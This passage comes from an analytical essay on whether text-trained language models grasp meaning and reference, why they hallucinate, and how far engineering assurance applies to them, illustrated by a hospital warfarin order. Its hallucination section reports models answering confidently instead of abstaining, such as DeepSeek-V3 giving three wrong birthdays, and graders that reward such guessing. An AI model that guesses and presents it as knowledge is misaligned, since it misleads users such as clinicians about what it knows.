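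This is good evidence that the tested models extracted little about dropped pronouns, but weaker evidence that the information is missing from the text. The ceiling seems to come from treating each utterance as one of 13 forms (the 12 pronouns and "dropped"), whereas the models receive the whole sentence. A question about having chewing gum is more likely to concern "you" than "I", and a calculation with 13 forms leaves out that clue. A better model could therefore exceed 0.94 without contradicting the theorem.

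The last test used an existing set of recorded games in which a speaker and a listener saw the same three colour chips, and the speaker typed a description such as "Darkish red" so that the listener could click on the right one. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener succeeded and trained decoders to guess the colour from the description alone. Counting a guess as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the true colour, on scales running from 0 to 1, they calculated a ceiling of 0.70 on accuracy, and none of the models exceeded it.

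Colours vary continuously, so this ceiling comes from a second theorem, whose proof appears to have a gap. The proof places reference points at least twice the permitted error apart, replaces each meaning with the nearest point, and applies the first theorem to those points. This assumes that any guess within the permitted error has the same nearest reference point as the true meaning, which isn't always true. With reference points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and a permitted error of 0.5, the values 0.49 and 0.51 are almost identical but have different nearest points. If a speaker means one or the other with equal chance, a system that always answers 0.5 succeeds every time, yet the calculation gives a ceiling of about 77%. So 0.70 is better read as an estimate than as a proven limit. The gap does not affect the theorem for finite sets of meanings.

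Cheng and Cotterell tested models with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and they expect leading models to get closer to the ceiling. A more important limitation is that they gave the models each utterance without its context. A deployed assistant usually receives the earlier messages in a conversation, and often instructions and documents too. All of this text moves from C into U, which can reduce the uncertainty and raise the ceiling. If the ward's convention about "until Thursday" is in the assistant's instructions, the uncertainty about the dose can disappear.

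The theorem also has less to do with learning from text than its title suggests. It limits the information in an utterance, and it applies to any listener who has only that utterance, including a person, and to any method of training. The decoders in the experiments were even trained on the true meanings. The octopus argument, by contrast, is about what a learner can get from a lifetime of utterances.

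### Does meaning need reference?

Several philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the octopus argument's premise that meaning requires a link to things outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that "justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to its referent, and that people understand "perpetual motion machine" although none can exist. Even for concrete objects, reference often seems secondary. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Anyone who knows the term can recognise these as stamps without having considered them before, so a list of past referents can't determine the term's meaning.

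Piantadosi and Hill prefer conceptual role theory, in which a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts. A stamp, for example, is roughly something people buy and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but has other parts. Similarly, people lacked part of the meaning of "water" before they knew its chemical composition, but the word was not meaningless then.

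Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal these relations because human concepts shaped it, much as astronomers can infer gravity from the movements it shapes. They compare text to a lower-dimensional shadow of thought, and cite results showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a complicated system from a single series of measurements. They also cite experiments in which models trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour space and could match it to real colours after a few examples.

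The analogy with measurements is weaker evidence than the experiments, because reconstruction theorems hold only under certain conditions and nobody has shown that human conversation meets them. Piantadosi and Hill conclude from it only that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can infer from text.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that text-trained models have no meanings at all. But it supports only the weak version of the distributional hypothesis, since it treats text as evidence of the relations that make up meaning. Piantadosi and Hill also accept reference as one aspect of meaning, which matters for some concepts and not for others. It surely matters for warfarin, since a nurse has to know which tablets the word refers to.

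### Do a model's words refer?

In another reply, *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) accept that reference matters but deny that a speaker needs direct contact with the thing referred to. They begin with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", though the ants have not said anything. Luke, a student, texts the same sentence after reading it in a one-line article, which is all he has ever read about Peano. He has said something false, because Gödel proved the result. But to be wrong about Peano, Luke must have referred to him, even though his only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

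This is an example of externalism, the view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head. When Luke says "Peano", he refers to Peano because his community's use of the name goes back to the man himself. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to those who can. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history, since people used them to refer to things. That may be enough for the words the model produces to refer too.

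They compare this with a person called Izzy, who has been isolated since birth in a chamber with only a text screen. If Izzy learned to converse through the screen, most people would presumably accept that he could refer to Peano. His position is very similar to the octopus's, but the opposite intuition about him comes just as easily, which is a good reason not to rely much on either story.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community in the relevant sense. They leave open whether belonging requires an intention to use words as others do, and they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer.

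Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history alone doesn't determine what it refers to. The philosopher Saul Kripke, on whose work the externalist argument draws, wrote that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Ostertag adds that every event in the history of the word "water" that involved H₂O also involved oxygen, so something else must explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. This seems a serious problem for the claim that history is sufficient. It doesn't show that models' words fail to refer, since a model might have suitable intentions, or a better theory might not require them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues similarly, accepting externalism but questioning whether words can refer without speakers' intentions.

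In *On the referential capacity of language models*, a rejoinder published in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2026, Baggio and Murphy question how far the argument extends beyond names like "Peano". Words such as "now", "here" and "you" have no single referent that a chain of past uses could lead back to, because what they refer to depends on who is speaking, when and where. Baggio and Murphy also distinguish modelling other people's intentions, which may help a system predict text, from forming one's own intentions.

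Their first point applies to the doctor's note. The history of the word "warfarin" may well connect it to the drug, whoever or whatever writes it, but which Thursday the doctor meant depends on when the doctor wrote the note, not on the history of the word "Thursday". A system can know when the note was written only if the record includes a date.

### What do images, tools and dialogue change?

Most current assistants learn from more than text, so the octopus argument no longer describes them well. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with grounding data, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intended. In their example, a model trained on text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs couldn't answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?", because nothing would connect the words to the pictures, as captions do.

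However, training on images doesn't help with information that is missing when someone uses the model. In Cheng and Cotterell's Mandarin test, the models trained on images did no better than the others, but they too received only the subtitles. A frame from the programme might have shown whom the speaker was addressing.

An image doesn't automatically settle what a word refers to either. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2026) studied how models that take both images and text refer to objects in a scene, including out-of-place ones. It concluded that the models balance information about the object with information about its surroundings. That is often sensible, as people do it too, but on a hospital ward a model could mistake the wrong box for warfarin because it is on the shelf where the warfarin is normally kept.

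Tools let a model call other programs, which can supply context as text. With access to the operating schedule, an assistant can find out that the patient has surgery on Wednesday, and it may find how to interpret "until Thursday" in the hospital's rules. It still cannot look up what nobody recorded, such as an agreement the doctor and a nurse made in the corridor.

The most direct remedy is for the system to ask the doctor. An answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit, which is exactly what the Thursday dose requires. Asking "Should the patient have Thursday's dose?" could raise the best possible accuracy from 50% to 100% if the doctor answers clearly. Cheng and Cotterell's analysis does not include this option because it covers only a single message in one direction. Dialogue helps only if the system recognises that the note is ambiguous and asks, instead of choosing the more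 likely reading without comment.

### Missing a meaning and having none

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language technology researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some of the disagreement probably comes from confusing the claim that a text-only system can't recover every intended meaning with the claim that its words have no meaning.

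The first claim is true whenever the same words could express different intentions and the system lacks the context to tell them apart. The same is true of people. A nurse who finds "Hold the warfarin until Thursday" on a scrap of paper, with no date or name, can't work out everything the doctor meant, but nobody would conclude that the nurse doesn't understand English.

The second claim depends on what meaning is, which neither impossibility theorem addresses. Merrill and colleagues assume that expressions have values and ask whether a learner can tell which expressions have the same value. Cheng and Cotterell assume that speakers have intended meanings and ask how often a listener can guess them. A conceptual role theorist can accept both theorems and still hold that a model's words are meaningful.

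According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick thinks researchers should settle the question by studying models' internal representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone. Paperno (2026) draws on such research in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* to argue that models encode both what an expression refers to and how the expression presents it. This kind of evidence can show whether a model has the relations that conceptual role theory requires, but it can't settle the dispute with externalists, who think reference depends partly on a word's history outside the model.

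Settling that dispute wouldn't do much to help a hospital decide whether to trust the system. Luke refers to Peano even though what he says about him is false. Similarly, a model's "warfarin" could refer to warfarin even in a schedule entry that lists the drug on the wrong day.

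## Do language models' errors come from learning by distribution?

Language models sometimes produce fluent, plausible but false statements, which engineers call hallucinations. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay in the journal *Critical AI*, argues that these errors are a by-product of the distributional hypothesis. On this view, a model learns how words relate to other words, but nothing in its design connects words to things, so even its true statements are true by accident. A schedule entry that lists warfarin on the wrong day would then be a normal product of the method rather than a malfunction.

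*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple program that casts doubt on this explanation. The program answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions with correct answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Its words aren't connected to things either, but it never states a falsehood, so a lack of reference isn't enough to produce hallucinations. The essay also accepts that training on human feedback has made false statements less frequent, so the design alone doesn't determine how frequent they are.

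At least four things can lead a model to state a falsehood. The text it learned from may not settle the fact, it may have learned a shortcut that fails, its training may have rewarded guessing, or the program that draws tokens at random may draw a bad one. (Missing context, such as a ward's convention about "until Thursday", causes further errors that nobody reading the note alone could avoid.)

### Facts that appear only once

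*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers a model trained on text that contains no falsehoods. Each document states at most one fact, and the facts are arbitrary, like what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, so a learner can't work one out from the others. The model is also calibrated, which roughly means that if one groups statements by the probability the model gives them, each group is as common in real text as the model predicts.

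Some facts in future text will be missing from the training text, and a calibrated model has to reserve the right amount of probability for them. But it can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. Since the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods.

To estimate how much probability that is, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

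hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, M is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n, F is the number of true facts and H is the number of possible false ones. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

For lunches, H is enormous compared with F, so the third term hardly matters. But for birthdays there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82. The formula is therefore useless unless more than 82% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday.

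Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later proved a version that works for birthdays. It also covers questions and the answer "I don't know":

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered nowhere else in the training data, and δ measures miscalibration. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.2, and the error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if δ is negligible. They also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, so the lower bound is close to the best possible. With only one million examples and the same s, the bound falls to about 8%.

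Real models follow the formula only loosely. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to fit exact weights for facts seen once and for miscalibration, but the weights varied a lot with model type, capacity and data, so they used the theorem only as a guide to how the quantities are related. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the claim that it does so at roughly the rate of missing facts. It also notes that a version with weaker assumptions becomes uninformative when there is too much training text relative to the number of unseen statements.

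The theorems also don't cover many of the errors people worry about. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules. They also find none for it to invent references to published articles, because most references appear many times, and they suggest that limited capacity may explain those errors. They see no clear statistical argument for errors about a document given to the model, since one could check the output against the document. The hospital's model receives the doctor's note, so the birthday argument doesn't explain why it would enter the wrong day.

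### Generating text and judging it

Kalai and colleagues derive their birthday result from a more general theorem that relates writing valid statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and the other half are drawn at random from a set E of plausible errors. To make a language model take the test, count it as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. If it misjudges a share e of the items, then

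error rate of generated text ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. A model that misjudges 10% of the items must therefore generate errors about 20% of the time or more, provided the last two terms are small.

In the proof, 2e equals the share of errors the model accepts plus the share of valid items it rejects, because each half of the test has equal weight. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the probability that the model generates an accepted error is at least the share of errors it accepts. The share of valid items it rejects is within δ of the probability that it generates a rejected item. A rejected item is either an error or one of at most |V| valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding the limits on the two shares gives the bound.

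Training on raw text tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling that probability down would improve its score on the next-token objective. Training a model to predict text well therefore also pushes it to produce errors wherever it can't distinguish valid statements from invalid ones.

Learning by distribution does cause errors here, but only in the statistical sense of "distribution". The proof applies to any method that fits probabilities to examples of any kind, and it doesn't rely on Harris's idea that a word's contexts reveal its meaning.

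Some errors come from a model that is too simple. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but both openings end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them. If the openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A model with a longer context can get both right, and it also learns from the distribution of words.

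### An argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion without using probabilities. They define a world by a function f that gives the one correct output for every possible input, and they say a model hallucinates if its output differs from f's on any input.

We can list all the models of some kind as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Let f(s) be the correct answer to input s. If we choose f so that f(sᵢ) differs from hᵢ's answer to sᵢ for every i, each model is wrong about at least one input. If f(sᵢ) differs from the answers that all the models from h₀ to hᵢ give to sᵢ, each model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. The list can include each model at every stage of its training, so more training doesn't help.

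The proof is sound, but it constructs f only to contradict the models, and f needn't correspond to anything people want to know. The construction relies only on the models being computer programs, so it would also work against a program of hand-written logical rules and can't show that distributional learning is at fault.

The theorem also doesn't show how often errors occur. A model that was wrong only about questions longer than a million words would be wrong about infinitely many inputs, and its users might never notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger theorem, that every language model fails under the same standard of correctness, but argues that such errors can be rare enough not to matter.

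### Abstaining

Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" is an error unless f happens to give that answer. The other theorems allow for abstaining. A model that answers "I don't know" about every birthday it hasn't seen makes no false statements, but it is miscalibrated, because that answer appears more often in its output than in the training text. Kalai and Vempala therefore warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They note that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before post-training and less so afterwards, and suggest that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration.

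Post-trained models still guess. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. When abstaining earns nothing, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.3 points per question by guessing, so developers who aim for high scores will favour models that guess.

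Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the same guess now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average. A hospital might choose t = 0.999 for drug schedules, so that one wrong entry would cancel the points from 999 right ones.

This explanation is plausible, and it has nothing to do with distributional semantics, since students guess in exams for the same reason. But it shows only that the tests reward guessing, not how much of the models' guessing results from that. The remedy also requires a model to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. In Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, the computer scientist Mor Geva says this is really hard for models.

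### Drawing tokens at random

A model supplies probabilities, and a separate rule turns them into text. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct day for a dose. If the rule samples at random from the model's probabilities, the system will enter a wrong day one time in twenty, even though the correct day has the highest probability. Always choosing the most likely token would prevent that error.

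Always choosing the most likely next word wouldn't help a model with a birthday that wasn't in its training data, because the most likely date is still almost certainly wrong. It can also cause new errors. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.4, and three others, with a probability of 0.2 each, all begin with the same word. That word has a probability of 0.6, so the model will choose it and miss the most likely answer.

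According to Communications of the ACM, choosing the most likely token may make errors worse than considering a wider range of options. Hadas Orgad and colleagues at the Technion in Israel could recover correct answers by examining a model's internal state. In cases like these, the model has learned enough from its text to answer correctly, but the rule for selecting tokens fails to produce that answer.

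### Answering from the sentence pattern

A model can also learn the wrong thing from its training text. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models associate a topic with a sentence's grammatical pattern, meaning its sequence of parts of speech. They took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each of 17 relations, such as which country a city is in, its own pattern. The wording was always neutral, as in "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 such examples.

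In the test, the models had to supply the last name. Shaib and colleagues changed the wording in several ways, and also put each pair of names into sentences that belonged to another relation. These are the shares of correct answers for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters and had already had post-training:

| Change to the wording | Sentence for the same relation | Sentence for another relation |
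|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing key words with their opposites barely changed accuracy, but switching to another relation's sentence with much the same meaning cut it by more than half. The smaller models behaved similarly, with or without post-training.

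Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, illustrates the study with "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model may answer "France". The article says that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. "Often" is too strong for the random-word questions, which the three models answered correctly between 13% and 27% of the time. The result for antonyms is better evidence that a pattern can override meaning.

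The experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut, but not how often they learn it in ordinary training. The sentences were worded neutrally, so the pattern was the only clue within each one to the relation it expressed, and using that clue was reasonable.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they hadn't trained. In judging whether a message was positive or negative, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters was right 85% of the time with synonyms of familiar patterns and 48% with synonyms of unfamiliar ones. For GPT-4o the figures were 69% and 36%. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A model that fails on one wording will probably fail on a close synonym too, so some of the drop would appear even without a shortcut. They describe their GPT-4o results as speculative because they couldn't confirm what it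 was trained on. They also tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Communications of the ACM describes a similar failure outside language. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi journeys in New York, and it learned to give usable routes. But its internal map of Manhattan included nonexistent flyovers and street connections, and the model proposed impossible routes when the researchers added closures and diversions.

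Of the four sources of error, shortcuts best fit the *Critical AI* essay's explanation. Next-token training rewards a model for using anything in the context that helps prediction, whether or not it bears on meaning. But image classifiers make the same kind of mistake when they rely on the background instead of the object, so the problem comes from learning from correlations in general. Shaib and colleagues recommend training on more varied sentence patterns within each subject, which would improve the training text without changing the distributional method.

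### Are current models still distributional?

Mickus does not explain why his account of distributional models leaves out models trained on human feedback. The likely reason is that their probabilities no longer come from text alone, since post-training adds evidence from people's judgements and automatic checks.

In preference training, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second program to predict which ones they prefer. They then adjust the model so that its answers earn a high predicted score, or reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version, the best solution is

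new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model answers a question about an obscure birthday with "I don't know" 10% of the time and with a date 90% of the time. If β is 1 and raters' preferences give "I don't know" a reward 3 points higher, it rises to 69%. If raters prefer a confident date by the same margin, it falls below 1%. So preference training can reduce guessing or encourage it, depending on what raters reward.

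Raters can contribute information that word counts lack by looking up a birthday or checking a drug chart before choosing an answer. How much they contribute depends on whether they check. Communications of the ACM warns that they may inadvertently reward answers without promoting truthfulness.

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that the distributional basis survives this training. Without a penalty for straying from the original model, the model could drift into gibberish that happens to earn high rewards, so developers have to preserve most of what it learned from text. As a result, it still can't distinguish what belongs to a word's meaning from what merely accompanies it. *Nurse* often occurs with *hospital* because of what nurses do, and with *she* because most nurses are currently women, but the model learns both only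 as co-occurrences.

The formula supports Resnik up to a point, since it only reweights answers the model could already give. But Resnik is writing about social bias, and factual errors may be easier to reduce, because a model can answer "I don't know" more often without a new understanding of birthdays.

Automatically checked rewards depart further from text statistics. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. For code, the program might run a set of tests. Google's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a separate program accepts or rejects each one. The reward depends on whether the code works or the proof is valid, not on how common similar text is. Bender and Koller counted tests of this kind as partial grounding when they appeared in training text, and here a program applies them to the model's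 own attempts.

Current assistants therefore started by learning from distribution but no longer learn only from it. Zimmerman and colleagues took the success of language models as a sign that the distributional hypothesis is sufficient. Their argument is now weaker, because some of that success comes from evidence other than distribution. For the same reason, we can't attribute every remaining error to learning from distribution.

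Recent results suggest that the added training helps with some kinds of error much more than others. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. But when they asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, R1 invented one and got the university and year wrong. Although these are single examples, not error rates, they fit the theory, since a model can work out a count from the question but can't deduce a title it never learned.

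Negation falls between these cases. GPT-5.6 Luna often overlooked "not" in Yoon and colleagues' tests despite its post-training, but extra training on such questions helped a smaller model. That training was possible because a program could check the answers against known facts. A program can't check what a doctor meant by "until Thursday" unless the doctor's intention is on record.

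## Does a dependable system need a theorem behind it?

People can reasonably rely on some things that nobody has proved, but a tool that works in general may not work well enough in a particular case. A hospital manager deciding whether a language model should fill in drug schedules therefore can't settle the question just by noting that nobody has proved the link between distribution and meaning, or that the model generally works.

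### Relying on what nobody has proved

Much of the encryption that protects online banking depends on unproved mathematical assumptions. Multiplying 53 by 61 is easy, but finding those two factors from 3,233 takes longer, and the difference grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Some encryption schemes publish the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. Anyone who could find the primes could read the messages. No published method can do this on an ordinary computer in a useful amount of time, but nobody has proved that such a method doesn't exist.

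For some encryption schemes, cryptographers have proved a conditional theorem: anyone who could break the scheme could also factor the large number it relies on. Engineers then treat the encryption as secure and build on it. Paulson (2025) writes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that people who verify a security design typically assume its encryption is unbreakable, and that someone has to address every such assumption, though not necessarily with a formal proof. Decades of failed public attempts support the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard, and designers choose numbers far larger than anyone has factored. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor them quickly. Because designers had stated the assumption openly, they knew which systems they would have to replace.

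Engineers measure the strength of steel rather than deducing it from axioms. They pull sample bars until the bars give way, and they allow for variation. Suppose the bars yield at an average stress of 400 units, with a standard deviation of 20. If the results follow a bell curve, only about 5% of bars yield below 400 − 1.64 × 20, or 367. Dividing this by a safety factor of 1.5 gives a working limit of about 245. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) write in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that no one can deduce logically that bridges stand, and that engineers never take "reliable" to mean "perfect".

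They also give the example of the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm, which reorders large tables of numbers so that engineering calculations run faster. Programmers knew from tests and daily use that it was far better than the original Cuthill–McKee algorithm, and they used it for years before anyone proved why.

So the lack of a proof isn't enough reason to reject the distributional hypothesis. But unlike the hypothesis, the assumptions about factoring and steel specify what will hold and under what conditions. The factoring assumption covers practically every key of the recommended kind, and the steel limit applies to every bar that meets the standard. "Words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings" includes no limit or list of exceptions.

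Safety factors also depend on continuity. A slightly heavier lorry bends a bridge slightly more, so extra steel protects against small errors in the calculation. De Millo and colleagues argue that programs aren't like this, because changing a single line can ruin one in ways nobody predicted. Small changes in language can also have large effects. Replacing "hold" with "continue" reverses an order, and Hasan and colleagues found that even a rewording that preserves the logic can greatly change a model's accuracy. Language systems therefore have no obvious equivalent of extra steel.

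### What "it works" leaves out

People who say that a system works usually mean that it works on average. Let e be the share of all notes that a model gets wrong, and q the share of notes that are of some particular kind. All the errors might fall on notes of that kind, so the average guarantees only that

error rate on that kind ≤ min(1, e/q)

If the model gets 0.1% of all notes wrong, and 2% of notes tell a nurse to hold a drug, it could be wrong about 5% of those. If only 0.1% of notes concern a particular rare drug, it could get every one of them wrong and still be 99.9% accurate overall. The average guarantees nothing about a single note. The distributional hypothesis is an even weaker basis for reliance because it doesn't supply a value for e.

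Medicine depends on averages too. A patient takes a drug because it helped most people in a trial, although nobody can prove that it will help this patient. Relying on a language system's average accuracy is similarly reasonable when nothing marks the case as unusual and the patient can tolerate an occasional failure. Average accuracy isn't enough when the case has a feature that makes errors more likely, such as a negation or an unfamiliar drug name, and the hospital can't accept even a small number of wrong doses.

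### What a proof about a program covers

Since the late 1960s, computer scientists have tried to guarantee that a program behaves correctly on every input by proving that it meets its specification, an exact statement of what it should do. Suppose a small conventional program receives each order as a drug, an action and a date, and builds the schedule. Its specification might require that after "hold until D", no dose appears before date D. A single proof could establish this for all drugs and dates.

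De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that proofs that programs are correct would never give people much confidence in real software. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, use it and look for mistakes. Even then, a mistake can go unnoticed for years, as it did for eleven in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. The proof for even a small program can run to dozens of tedious pages that nobody would read. De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that people's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal.

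The replies appeared that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). The computer scientist Leslie Lamport compared programmers who only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by trying it on some diagrams. He considered a program without an argument for its correctness just a conjecture. W. D. Maurer, who taught program verification, conceded that although someone can prove that a program meets its specification, no one can prove that the specification is what the users wanted. A verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't.

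De Millo and colleagues answered that no objective evidence showed that verification found errors as effectively as ordinary testing. Lamport later wrote, in a note on his *Letter to the Editor*, that their paper had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions. He thought it contrasted sensible engineering with an unrealistic idea of verification held only by naive supporters, though he admitted that there were quite a few of them.

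Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs for an operating-system kernel, seL4, and a compiler, CompCert, so De Millo and colleagues were wrong to predict that no verifier would ever pass a complex real-life program. Computers check these proofs, so it matters less that few people want to read them. The objection about the informal step still applies. In the hospital, someone or something has to turn "Hold the warfarin until Thursday" into a drug, an action and a date, and the proof about the schedule begins only after that.

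The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988) and concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of how a running program will perform isn't possible even in theory. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and a proof can't rule out a faulty memory chip or a power cut.

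Ten researchers, including Ardis and Basili, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They complained that people in their field had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that some had, and there is good evidence for this. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, as writing that deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it.

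Barwise, the logician whose account of "every" appeared earlier, gives the most useful explanation of the dispute. A proof is about a mathematical model, such as an idealised circuit in which every component works perfectly. Its conclusion applies to a real computer to the extent that the model fits the computer. Usually nobody can prove that the model fits, but people can have very good reasons to think so. Barwise uses the term "Fallacy of Identification" for forgetting the difference between a model and the thing it represents. He also thinks Fetzer was too pessimistic. All applied mathematics has this gap, he argues, and models of computers fit better than most because people designed the computers and know how they work.

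This reply works much less well for the theorems about text and meaning. English speakers, unlike circuits, were not designed, and the models of them are far cruder. Merrill and colleagues' theorem about entailment, for instance, assumes that speakers avoid redundancy, but real writers don't. A proof based on a poor model may justify less confidence than an unproved but thoroughly tested rule.

Fetzer (1990) later drew a practical conclusion that both sides of the debate could accept. He wrote that people can risk running a video game that someone has only assessed formally, but not a radiation therapy system. For a system like that, they also have to test the real machine.

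### The argument from understanding

Testing alone can't show that failures are as rare as some systems require. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines assurance as the process of justifying a claim that harmful failures won't happen or will be very rare, with "rare" defined by a number. For airliners, the number is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which is far longer than anyone can run tests. Engineers therefore also examine how the system works and how its makers built it, to find reasons to believe it contains few or no faults. A manageable amount of testing can then add to their confidence.

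This requires nearly complete understanding. Engineers have to identify how the system could cause harm, state what it must do to avoid that harm, and show that these requirements are sufficient where people will use the system. They then have to show that the detailed specification meets those requirements and that the finished system matches the specification. They also have to show that anything in the system that doesn't come from the requirements, such as unused functions in a software library, can't do serious harm.

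Machine learning doesn't allow this, according to a companion paper, *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024). Developers train a system on examples and hope that it will also work on similar cases. Its behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers that nobody chose individually or can read as a design. Formal methods can verify small neural networks, but not networks as large as a language model, and language models also lack formal specifications. Tests can cover only a small fraction of possible inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think that strong assurance for a machine-learning component on its own is currently infeasible.

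The point about parts with no stated purpose seems to me the hardest to answer, since it applies to almost everything inside a language model. A hospital might need a model only to read drug orders, but the same numbers also encode poetry, football results and whatever shortcuts helped predict the training text. No one can say which of these will affect how the model reads the next order.

The argument is strong for failure rates like those of airliners, but it doesn't rule out every serious use of language models. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that when the stakes are lower, testing and experience of use, combined with limited analysis, can support a plausible case. Their claim of infeasibility is a judgement about current techniques, so it could change if techniques improve.

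They overstate their case when they conclude that language models have no model of the world and are therefore "completely unpredictable". They also accept in the same paper that implicit models may emerge from training. GPT-4o got nearly all of Sun and Venant's simplest descriptions right, which a completely unpredictable system wouldn't do. But their argument requires only the weaker claim that nobody understands these models well enough to rule out rare, dangerous errors, which is much harder to dispute.

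### Assurance cases

Engineers set out their reasons for confidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Many industries call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual parts:

- A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "No more than one schedule entry in 100,000 contradicts the doctor's order."
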